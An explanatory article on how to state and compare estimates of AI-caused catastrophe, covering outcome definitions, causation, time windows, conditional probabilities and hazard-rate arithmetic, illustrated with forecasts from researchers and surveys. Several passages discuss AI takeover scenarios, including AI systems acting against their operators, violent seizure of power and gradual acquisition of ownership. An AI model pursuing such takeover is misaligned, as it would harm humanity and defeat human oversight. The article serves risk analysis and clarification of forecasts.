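# Estimating the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe within a fixed period, such as the next ten years

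## What a complete estimate has to state

An estimate of AI catastrophe risk is a probability that artificial intelligence will cause a disaster as large as human extinction or close to it. For near dates, published estimates from AI researchers, professional forecasters and survey respondents range from well under 1% to over 35%. Some of that spread is real disagreement about how dangerous AI is, but much of it arises because the forecasters meant different disasters, covered different years, and only some of them assumed that AI will first become as capable as people.

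On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on the social network X. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Less than an hour and a half later, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, replied that he agreed and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger's post had 40 million views by the time Zeteo published *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which includes both posts.

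Coxon and Hubinger both wrote "decade", but Coxon's period ends around 2030, while Hubinger's, on the ordinary reading, lasts ten years and ends in September 2036. Only Hubinger gave a probability. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could come "in the next few years". The opening line of Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) used "this decade" for all three periods.

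Some coverage then moved the 10% to the earlier date. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quoted Hubinger correctly but a few lines later restated his words as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". The Irish Times column *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) used the same date, and its summary put the odds of humans still existing in 2030 at almost 90%. Fortune (2026) was more careful and kept Hubinger's "within the next decade".

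Mistaking a 10% chance of extinction over ten years for a 10% chance by the end of 2030 roughly doubles the claim, if the risk is the same every year. A 10% risk over the ten years from September 2026 would mean about 1.05% a year, or about 4.4% by the end of 2030. A 10% risk by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% by September 2036, if the yearly risk stayed constant. Hubinger did not say how he would spread the risk over the years, so neither 4.4% nor 10% is his figure for 2030.

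### Probabilities, AGI and p(doom)

Hubinger's 10% is a subjective probability, which measures how strongly a person believes that something will happen, given what that person knows. Nobody can calculate it from past cases, as an insurer does for house fires, because AI has never wiped out humanity. Someone who says 10% regards the event as about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer who has offered 10% to 20%, told CNN in August 2026 that anybody giving such figures is "really just making a wild guess", and Shendruk doubts that they mean anything.

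An estimate given in words, though, can mean very different probabilities to different people. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* describes two people who both call themselves optimistic, one meaning a risk below 1% and the other a risk below 20%. Warnings can be ambiguous in the same way. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), alignment researcher Paul Christiano said the day after Hubinger's post that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A reader could take "meaningful risk" to mean 3% or 40%.

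Probabilities can also rest on assumptions. A conditional probability is the chance of something if something else is true; an unconditional probability assumes nothing. Take a gardener with tomato seedlings outdoors and a 40% chance of frost tonight. If frost comes, the seedlings have a 50% chance of dying. If it doesn't, slugs and bad luck still leave a 5% chance. The unconditional probability that they die is

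0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.23, or 23%.

One neighbour might report 50% and another 23% while agreeing about everything. The first has assumed frost.

In conditional forecasts about AI, the condition is usually the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do. People disagree about how capable AI must be to count as AGI. According to a headline linked from Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Nvidia's chief executive has declared that AGI has already arrived. For anyone who agrees, the condition "if AGI arrives" is already met. Superintelligence goes further than AGI and means AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) introduction to extinction risk, Bensinger, tanagrabeast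 and colleagues (2025) expect superintelligence to follow quickly after AGI. Not everyone does, so a forecast that assumes AGI can differ a good deal from one that assumes superintelligence.

People informally call all these numbers p(doom), the probability of doom. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) describes it as a best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and notes that some people mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Scribner lists 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and around 20% from Elon Musk, but gives no dates for either.

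### An ambiguity noticed early

None of this was news in September 2026. On 1 January 2024 King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, had set out four things that people might mean by the term:

- the chance that AI kills us within 5–10 years;
- the chance that AI kills us within 80–200 years;
- the chance that, if AGI arrives, we die shortly afterwards;
- the chance that, if superintelligence arrives, we die shortly afterwards.

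King added that there were about ten more. According to a footnote, the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills us at any time in the future, and many people also count nuclear war and climate change.

The first two items differ only in their years. The last two measure time from when a certain kind of AI appears, instead of using calendar dates. King argued that a disagreement over one item may be unrelated to a disagreement over another. For example, two people can disagree on the first because one of them doubts that language models, the technology behind current chatbots, can ever become AGI, but agree on the third because both think AGI would be very hard to align.

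Readers of the post found more gaps. One gave the example of Alice, whose p(doom) is 90%, and Bob, whose p(doom) is 5%. Both think it very likely that AI will take power away from humanity, and neither much expects it to kill everyone. Their figures differ because Alice counts the loss of power as doom and Bob doesn't. Another reader asked how to count disasters that don't involve AI, and King conceded that this was another source of confusion. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where *Stop talking about p(doom)* also appeared, a commenter objected that p(doom) ignores what people do about the risk, since the figure might be much lower with effective worldwide regulation than with none.

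In reply to some of this, another commenter on the forum observed that if AGI led to disaster within a few years or not at all, the chance of doom soon after AGI would be close to the overall chance of doom, and separating the two would gain little. The same commenter thought this argument had weakened as people came to worry about a wider range of threats, some of them slow. The argument also covers only the time after AGI, which may or may not arrive within a ten-year period.

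King proposed abandoning the term, and leaving out explicit numbers when talking to a general audience. For people who are used to probabilities, King recommended describing exactly which future events the number covers. The second recommendation now seems better for everybody, because general audiences were given numbers anyway.

### The four parts

A description of that kind has to settle four matters: the outcome, the way AI must have caused it, the window and the condition.

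The outcome is the event that must happen for the forecast to come true. Extinction, the death of every human, is the clearest choice, though many forecasters use a lower threshold. Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, reasonably asked which outcomes are similarly bad. People who repeat a forecaster's figure also sometimes attach it to a different outcome. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10–25%. But according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Amodei had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could describe a disaster that most people survive.

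The difference between extinction and a lesser catastrophe matters when anyone calculates with the probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers makes clear at the start that he means extinction by AI. He writes that if mathematicians could lower that probability by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation, which is 0.1% of the more than eight billion people alive. Had he meant a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the same reduction would save about 800,000.

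An estimate also has to state what counts as caused by AI, because people disagree about this. An AI system might act against the wishes of the people running it. A terrorist might use an obedient system to design a virus. Two governments might accidentally start a nuclear war during a race to build better AI, without any AI system doing anything unusual. Nearly everyone would count the first as a catastrophe caused by AI, and most would count the second, but whether to count the third is a matter of choice. A forecaster who counts all three should give a higher number than one who counts only the first, even if they agree about how likely each is.

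The window is the period within which the outcome must happen, and it needs a start and an end. It is easily left out when an estimate is reported, as Hinton's case shows. Bensinger and colleagues quote him giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity "in the next 20 years". In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", and Semafor reported that figure without a period. He may have been endorsing Hubinger's ten years, which would mean the same risk in half the time, or he may still have had 20 years in mind, in which case his view had hardly changed.

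The condition is whatever the forecaster assumes to be true. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. That is a very strong claim about what would follow superintelligence, but it doesn't include the probability that anyone will build it by a given year. Conditions can also concern human choices. A chart in Scribner's article shows experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophic harm from AI between 2025 and 2030 "under the current business path", which assumes that companies carry on as they are. The highest is 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities. Someone who expects strict new laws could accept the 21.5% estimate under that assumption and still think the harm less likely.

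### What Hubinger stated

Hubinger's short post covers these four points better than most p(doom) figures do. In a follow-up that Fox Business quotes, he says that he thinks the risk from present models is low and that he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

| Part | What Hubinger gave | What he left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
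| Outcome | AI kills "all humans", so extinction | Nothing of importance |
| Cause | AI; in the follow-up, superintelligence | How it would happen, and whether killings by people using AI count |
| Window | "within the next decade" | An exact end date, though September 2036 is the natural reading |
| Condition | None | Whether the 10% allows for superintelligence not arriving, and what he expects governments and companies to do |

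He left the size of the number partly open too, since "more than 10%" fits 11% as well as 60%.

According to the BBC report reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), Hubinger did not spell out how AI might wipe people out, which left critics to guess the cause. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport took him to mean a narrow class of present-day software, programs that prompt a language model for the next step and carry it out, running for days with hacking tools and without supervision. Newport concluded that companies could stop developing such programs with almost no loss of revenue. But Hubinger's follow-up points to a kind of system that does not exist yet, so Newport was rebutting a different forecast.

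The missing condition makes the most difference to the arithmetic. Hubinger wrote no "if", so his 10% is most naturally read as unconditional, already allowing for the chance that superintelligence does not arrive by 2036. But his worry is about superintelligence, and people who often think about one scenario can start to assume it will happen. Suppose, purely for illustration, that he gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving by then and sees no other route to extinction. If the 10% is unconditional, he must put the risk at 20% once superintelligence arrives. If he was assuming its arrival, both figures halve, to 10% once it arrives and 5% overall.

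A forecaster can close all these gaps in a few lines. With 12% as an arbitrary figure, and with Hubinger's outcome and period, a full statement would read:

> As of 8 September 2026, I estimate a 12% chance that AI will have caused human extinction by 8 September 2036. I count AI as the cause if AI systems acted against the wishes of the people responsible for them, or if people used AI to carry out an attack they could not have managed without it. The figure is unconditional, so it already accounts for the chance that AGI or superintelligence does not arrive in that time, and for what I expect governments and companies to do about the risk.

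## Which outcome counts as a catastrophe

Hubinger estimated the chance of extinction. Most published figures are for less severe outcomes, and a few are for disasters that could kill fewer people than an airliner crash.

Among recent large surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the mildest outcome, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about such an event in May and June 2026. LEAP regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a tested record of unusually accurate forecasts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Many forecasting studies use a much higher threshold,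 a global catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. With today's population, that means over 800 million deaths. AI takeover is a different kind of outcome, in which AI systems gain control over the world that humans cannot take back, whether or not anybody dies.

| Outcome | Probability | Window | Who gave it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | About 15% | By 2031 | Median LEAP expert (worked out below) |
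| More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or harm on a similar scale | 21.5% for the likeliest of 24 risks | 2025 to 2030, with no new safeguards | Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues |
| More than a tenth of humanity dead within five years | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if it is rapid | By 2030 | Median LEAP expert |
| AI takeover | About 35% | Ten years from 2026 | Buck Shlegeris, AI safety researcher |
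| Extinction | More than 10% | Ten years from September 2026 | Evan Hubinger |

Extinction would kill more than a tenth of humanity, and an event that kills a tenth of humanity kills more than a million people. So one person's probability estimates can't rise as the death toll rises. Takeover can't be ranked this way, because AI could take control without killing anyone. The estimates in the table don't follow this pattern because different people made them.

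Comparing the same people's forecasts of two outcomes by the same date is a fairer test of how much the outcome matters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports such forecasts from a 2022 tournament held by researchers affiliated with the institute. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it causes extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Changing the outcome from the death of a tenth of humanity to the death of everyone therefore divided the experts' figure by four and the superforecasters' by between five and six.

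### A catastrophe that need not kill anyone

The 21.5% in Scribner's chart comes from Saeri and colleagues, a team from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise what they said. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The team divided AI risk into 24 kinds, from toxic content to AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated only the kinds they knew about, so each figure is based on the answers of between 34 and 163 people.

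For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who put 60 points on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic" was giving a 10% chance of catastrophe. The published figure is the average across experts. Experts made these estimates both for "business as usual", where governments and organisations add no new AI-specific safeguards, and for "pragmatic mitigations", where they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

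Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had estimates of 10% or more. AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest, at 21.5%, followed by cyberattacks and weapons at 21.0%. Pragmatic mitigations lowered both to about 12%. Even with these mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

These percentages depend on how "catastrophic" was defined. The team gave the experts a grid of ten areas of harm, each with its own description of the worst level, and an outcome counted as catastrophic if it reached that level in any one area. For physical harm, the worst level was more than a million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence. For financial loss, it was $100 billion or more. For privacy, it was a total surveillance state or a global loss of privacy, and for democratic norms, it was global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule.

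A catastrophe defined as one outcome "or" another is at least as likely as the more likely of the two. Suppose an expert gives a 1% chance that AI-assisted cyberattacks kill a million people by 2030 and a 15% chance that they cost $100 billion. The chance of one or the other is then between 15% and 16%, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of the financial loss. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. An AI-caused loss of that size would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study, though few people who ask about p(doom) mean an event on that scale.

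Comparing a threshold for deaths with one for financial losses requires a dollar value for each death. Manifold's prediction market question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* uses $10 million. At that rate, the Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths equals $10 trillion, a hundred times its financial threshold of $100 billion, so the financial threshold is much easier to meet. The LEAP question uses the same financial threshold but measures something very different, because its threshold of fifty deaths equals only $500 million and an event would probably qualify through its deaths.

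Saeri and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that the levels may not match across areas, and that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. They add that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. The team raised the financial threshold from the $10 billion used in a pilot test because some AI risks may already cause that much damage in a year. They also say that the 10% line is only a reference level, and that small changes to the descriptions could move a risk across it.

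Much of this disappeared as the figures spread. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) kept the "or" but described the threshold as "an event", although the experts were rating all the harm from a risk over five years. In the University of Queensland's press release (2026), study co-author Michael Noetel said the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI by about 2030. That reduces 24 separate figures to a single, oddly low one. If dangerous capabilities alone carry a 21.5% chance, the chance of any AI catastrophe must be at least that high.

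It could be a good deal more. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85,

or an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. But the risks are not independent, and an AI-assisted bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability and warn readers against inferring a high one. Their data put it somewhere above 21.5% and don't say where.

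### Comparing the Delphi study with LEAP

The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Asked when it would happen if it happened at all, the experts put a quarter of the chance before or in 2031, and half by 2035. That gives

0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155,

or about 15% by 2031, and about 31% by 2035. These are products of medians, so no particular expert need have held them, but they should be near enough.

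At first, the 15% seems too low to fit with the Delphi results. The LEAP question requires only 50 deaths, compared with a million in the Delphi study. The dollar threshold is the same, and LEAP counts any kind of AI-driven event. Anyone who answered both questions and considered only deaths and money should give LEAP the higher number. Yet the Delphi experts gave 21.5% to a single kind of risk, over a slightly shorter period.

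Some of the difference comes from the other eight areas of harm, which include outcomes that would not count in LEAP. Power centralization got 18.0% in the Delphi study, and the end of democracy could put it at the worst level without any deaths or financial damage. False information got 12.8%, and the worst level for harmful content included a global breakdown of truth and trust.

The LEAP question is about one event, but harm can also build up slowly over five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. At that rate, losses would total about $100 billion in five years without any single event coming near the threshold. Only part of that crime involves AI, but the LEAP experts expect the yearly total to more than double by 2031 even if AI progress is slow, and the FBI's count leaves out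 most of the world.

The estimates also rest on different assumptions about safeguards. The Delphi study's business-as-usual scenario assumes no new ones, whereas LEAP respondents could allow for whatever they expected governments to do. The median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The highest Delphi figure with pragmatic mitigations is 12%, which is below LEAP's 15%.

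Saeri and colleagues also report means, while the LEAP figures are medians. If nine experts answer 10% and a tenth answers 90%, the median is 10% and the mean is 18%. The Delphi experts disagreed sharply about how much probability to put on the worst level, and that kind of disagreement tends to pull the mean above the median. They also chose their own fields of expertise, and people may well worry most about the risk they study.

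Together these differences could easily account for the gap, so the two surveys don't contradict each other. But they are consistent only if much of the Delphi figure comes from outcomes that don't involve mass death. We don't know how much, because the experts gave one number for all ten areas. The study cites forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths and produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The chance of a million deaths presumably lies between those estimates and the Delphi ones, but that range is too wide to be much use.

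In LEAP, superforecasters gave the 50-death event a 70% chance, compared with 62% from experts and 35% from the public. Yet in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had been much less worried than experts about AI killing a tenth of humanity. So a forecaster who gives a very low probability of extinction may still think serious AI accidents quite likely. LEAP's respondents most often expected the deaths to come from critical infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

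### Existential catastrophe and the cases it leaves out

For more severe outcomes, forecasters often use the term "existential catastrophe", which means extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Toby Ord's examples include an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship (Bales, 2025). It is hard to define when humanity has lost its potential, so researchers who want usable forecasts have had to replace the idea with something they can measure.

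Rosenberg and colleagues tried this in 2023, when they ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks. For this group, existential catastrophe meant that one of three things would happen:

- humanity goes extinct;
- world output stays below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years, starting before 2100;
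- the human population stays below one million for at least a million years, starting before 2100.

By the end, the median concerned participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%.

The conditions other than extinction are extreme. To meet the economic condition, world output, now around $100 trillion a year, would have to fall by about 99% and never recover. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would still leave about 80 million people, far too many to meet the population condition.

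Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that the definition covers, by his estimate, only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI takeover. In one scenario he thinks it misses, AI systems seize power violently and kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people, but leave the rest alive with a tiny share of the world's resources. In another, AI systems win legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning nearly everything. In both scenarios, the human population stays above a million and the AI-run economy grows enormously. The output condition misses such takeovers because more productive AI systems move the world further from meeting it.

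The researchers replied that they had wanted a definition closer to Ord's but could not find a satisfactory way to decide whether an unrecoverable dystopia had arrived. Their advisers from the concerned side had thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. Greenblatt suggested testing for takeover by asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. That seems to describe lost control better, but a judge would have to assess what AI systems could do, which is harder than counting survivors.

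The two groups might have disagreed only because of how catastrophe was defined. The sceptics might have expected AI to kill billions of people but not the last few survivors. To check, Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the probability that AI causes the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 32% among concerned participants and 1% among sceptics.

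| AI-caused outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Sceptic median | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe, as the project defined it | 20% | 0.12% | About 170 to 1 |
| More than 60% of humanity dead within five years | 32% | 1% | 32 to 1 |

The sceptics' figure rose eightfold, so they did think the last survivors would be hard to kill, or that society would respond in time. The disagreement shrank a great deal as a ratio but grew in percentage points, from about 20 to 31. The two sides still differed by a factor of 32 on the chance that most of humanity would die, so their disagreement was not over a definition. One sceptic said, though, that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy, since both are far too high.

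The 60% question doesn't resolve Greenblatt's objection, because a peaceful takeover wouldn't count as a catastrophe under it either. The project came closer to addressing it by asking when AI would replace humans as the main influence on the future, with at least as large an advantage over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. But people could bring about that situation deliberately by handing decisions to AI they trust, and not every participant would call it a disaster.

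### From takeover to deaths

Someone's probability of AI takeover can be several times their probability of extinction. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, said in 2026 that he puts AI takeover within the next ten years at about 35%. For what happens afterwards he mostly agrees with Greenblatt, whose guess is that a takeover would kill about half of the people then alive, on average, and would lead to extinction about 25% of the time. Multiplying the two gives

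0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875,

or about 9%.

That 9% is the chance that AI takes over by about 2036 and that humanity dies out as a result, perhaps as late as the 2330s. Shlegeris's ten years apply only to the takeover, and Greenblatt counts any extinction that a takeover causes within the following 300 years. The figure could easily be misreported as a ten-year risk of extinction, but extinction falls within the ten years only if the takeover comes early enough for the killing to finish before the period ends. If two-thirds of those extinctions took longer than a decade, no more than about 3% would be left. Extinction by some other route would add to this, but Shlegeris calls takeover the main reason he expects mass deaths in the next decade.

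Greenblatt's two guesses also say something about the outcome in between, the death of more than a tenth of humanity. If a takeover kills half of the people alive on average, it can't usually be almost bloodless. Let *x* be the chance that a takeover kills more than a tenth. The smallest *x* that fits comes from assuming that all such takeovers kill everybody and that the others kill exactly a tenth:

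*x* × 1 + (1 − *x*) × 0.1 = 0.5, so *x* ≈ 0.44.

Less extreme assumptions give a larger *x*, so the chance of a takeover within ten years that kills more than a tenth of humanity would be at least 0.35 × 0.44, or about 15%, and at most 35%. The figure could be lower for a global catastrophe as usually defined, which has to happen within five years, because Greenblatt gave no period for these deaths.

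Someone with Shlegeris's views could honestly report a p(doom) of 35% if doom means losing control, 15% or more if it means mass death, or 9% if it means extinction. He is probably less worried than Hubinger about extinction within ten years, since his figures imply a chance of less than 9% and Hubinger's estimate is "more than 10%". Comparing Hubinger's estimate with the 35% would make Shlegeris look much more worried.

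### When AI counts as the cause

None of these thresholds specifies how much of the harm AI must cause. The narrowest rule in use comes from a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, which covers an event that causes 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Forecasters at one point put the probability at 80%. On a plain reading, a terrorist attack planned with an AI system's help would not count if the system did exactly what the terrorist asked, because it would not be malfunctioning.

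The Metaculus figure of 80% is far above LEAP's 15% for about the same date, possibly because their dollar thresholds differ. Metaculus sets a higher death threshold than LEAP (100 rather than 50), so its question is easier to meet only through its lower dollar threshold ($1 billion rather than $100 billion). If the two groups agreed about everything, at least 65 of the 80 percentage points would have to come from malfunctions that cost between $1 billion and $100 billion and kill fewer than 50 people. That is possible, but the two groups probably disagree as well.

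Under the Manifold question's rules, an incident counts only if it follows directly from what an AI system decided, did or produced, and would not have happened otherwise. It doesn't count if people use AI merely as a tool, as they might use Photoshop. It does count if a person tells an AI system to cause a disaster and leaves the planning to the system. The question's author planned to cancel the bets for cases in between, which may be the most common ones. For example, an attacker who designs a virus over several months with an AI system would make some decisions and leave others to the system. Traders gave a 71% chance of an incident that counts by the end of 2030, with the threshold again at $1 billion or 100 deaths. At the time, they still gave 8% for 2025.

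Saeri and colleagues consider a much wider range of risks. Their list of 24 includes competition between AI developers, failures of regulation and environmental harm. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines environmental harm to include the energy that data centres use, so an AI system can contribute to it even when it works exactly as intended.

Counting more kinds of outcome as catastrophes can double an estimate, even when beliefs about how dangerous AI is stay the same. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* is an essay written for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070, it puts the chance of existential catastrophe from losing control of an AGI system at about 6%. Adding the other catastrophes related to AGI, including existing dangers that AI makes worse, brings the total to about 12%.

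Some of the difficulty would remain even with perfect knowledge of what happened. Suppose the chance of a terrorist attack that kills a million people is 1% over the next ten years without AI and 3% with it, and that every such attacker would use AI if it were available. A forecaster who counts every attack in which AI played a part should say 3%, one who counts only the risk that AI adds should say 2%, and one who counts only AI systems acting against their users' wishes should say zero. If the attack then takes place, there is a two-in-three chance that it would not have happened without AI, but nobody can tell whether that is true of this particular attack.

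A member of the Delphi panel raised the same problem with an example from medicine. Doctors use a statistical formula to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work, and some versions of it make certain groups of patients look healthier than they are. Those patients are then less likely to get a transplant, and some die waiting. The panel member thought the survey had left open whether a forecaster should count all those deaths as harm from the formula or compare them with what would have happened without it. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance does not cover. The choice matters less for a sudden disaster than for harms that build up through millions of ordinary decisions.

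Wars are even harder to classify. Suppose people start a nuclear war that would have killed 600 million without AI, but it kills 900 million because both sides let AI systems speed up their decisions. The war passes the threshold of a tenth of humanity only because of AI, but AI did not start it, and the 300 million deaths that AI added are well short of a tenth. The LEAP respondents split over cases like this. Some wrote that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine, and they gave AI a larger share of the total risk. Others thought the main dangers unrelated to AI were substantial on their own.

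## Which years the estimate covers

Forecasters set the period in one of three ways. Some name a calendar date, as in "by 2030". Some count forward from the day they speak, as Hubinger did with "within the next decade". Others start counting when AGI appears, as in "within ten years of building it".

A forecast that runs to a fixed date covers less time as that date approaches. When Hubinger wrote his post in September 2026, a forecast running to the end of 2030 covered about 4.3 years. At the end of 2028 it will cover two. Someone who gave 10% in September 2026, thinks the risk is the same every year and has learned nothing new should say about 5% at the end of 2028, without having become more optimistic. But someone who expects all the danger to come in 2030 should still say 10%.

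A rolling window has a fixed length and starts when the forecast is made. "Within ten years" ends in 2036 if someone says it in 2026, and in 2040 if they say it in 2030. The fixed length makes rolling windows good for tracking whether a person's view of the danger has changed. But an undated estimate is useless, because readers can't tell which ten years it covers.

A ten-year period counted from AGI's arrival has no calendar dates until then. If AGI arrives in 2028, the period ends in 2038, and if AGI never arrives, the period never starts. People may also disagree about whether it has started. Anyone who thinks AGI is already here, as Nvidia's chief executive does, should also think the ten years have begun.

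### Paul Christiano's estimates

Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined the board of its nonprofit in September 2026, has used more than one kind of time period in his estimates. In 2023 he posted a list of estimates to clear up confusion about what he meant by "doom". He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity somehow irreversibly messes up its future in that time. The ten years start when such AI is built, so neither figure is a forecast for 2033.

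At least one news report treated a similar estimate as a near-term forecast. Christiano had told a podcast that the chance of doom might be as high as 50% "shortly after" AI reaches human level. Fortune (2023) introduced this as a warning of calamity "in the near future", but his estimate would support that only if human-level AI was near.

The 2023 list also mixed time periods. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with no time limit, and the chance that a takeover kills most people within ten years of powerful AI at 11%. The second figure is half the first, but it leaves out anyone who dies later, so he could have expected more than half of takeovers to eventually kill most people. Christiano told a reader that he expected almost all the takeover risk to fall within the ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to separate the two periods.

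By September 2026 he was using ordinary years. The "meaningful risk" of losing control "in the very near term", which Semafor quoted, came from his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). In a footnote, he estimates that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

| Date | Outcome | Window | Christiano's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | AI takeover | No limit given | 22% |
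| 2023 | Most humans die | Ten years from powerful AI | 20% |
| 2023 | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Ten years from powerful AI | 46% |
| 9 September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year | 4% |
| 9 September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Three years | 15% |
| November 2026, lecture | Misaligned AI ends normal life | One year | "maybe 20 percent" |
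| 16 November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |

The 15% for three years is about two-thirds of the 22% he once gave for all time. He may now think AI is more dangerous, or he may mostly expect the same danger sooner. Timing probably explains a good part of the change, because Semafor describes him as having long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually, while he said in his September statement that an intelligence explosion could begin within months or take several years.

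The November figures are harder to compare. Christiano said in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that the risk of takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026) put the higher number in the headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. But if Christiano was thinking in ratios, anything above about 3% is closer to 10% than to 1%, so his September estimate of 4% would also fit. He had probably raised his estimate since then, because Constantin reports that he pointed to hundreds of new mathematical results from AI systems in about a month, but we can't tell how much he raised it.

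A few days earlier, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he had given "maybe 20 percent" for a broader outcome: that within a year you can't go about life normally, because AI has left you "dead or enslaved" or because of collateral damage. He had also said that building AI as fast as possible would make takeover "something like a coin flip". *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) opened by applying the coin flip to "the next year or so", but in the remarks it goes on to quote, only the 20 percent estimate specifies a year.

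In 2023, Christiano told readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures" and said that he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. He gave a similar disclaimer in September 2026. The period an estimate covers matters more than usual when the numbers are this rough, because mistaking three years for one can introduce a bigger error than the rounding.

### Yearly risk and total risk

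Each of these figures is a cumulative probability, the chance that something will have happened by a given time. That chance can't fall as the window gets longer, because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. The hazard rate is the probability that the event happens in a given year, if it has not happened before.

If the hazard rate *h* is the same every year, the chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − *h*. The chance of getting through *n* years is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, and the cumulative probability *P* is whatever remains:

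*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

A hazard rate of 1% over ten years gives 9.6%, close to the 10% that simple addition would give. At 10% a year, addition gives 100% and the formula gives 65%. To go the other way, from a total to a yearly rate, the formula becomes

*h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*).

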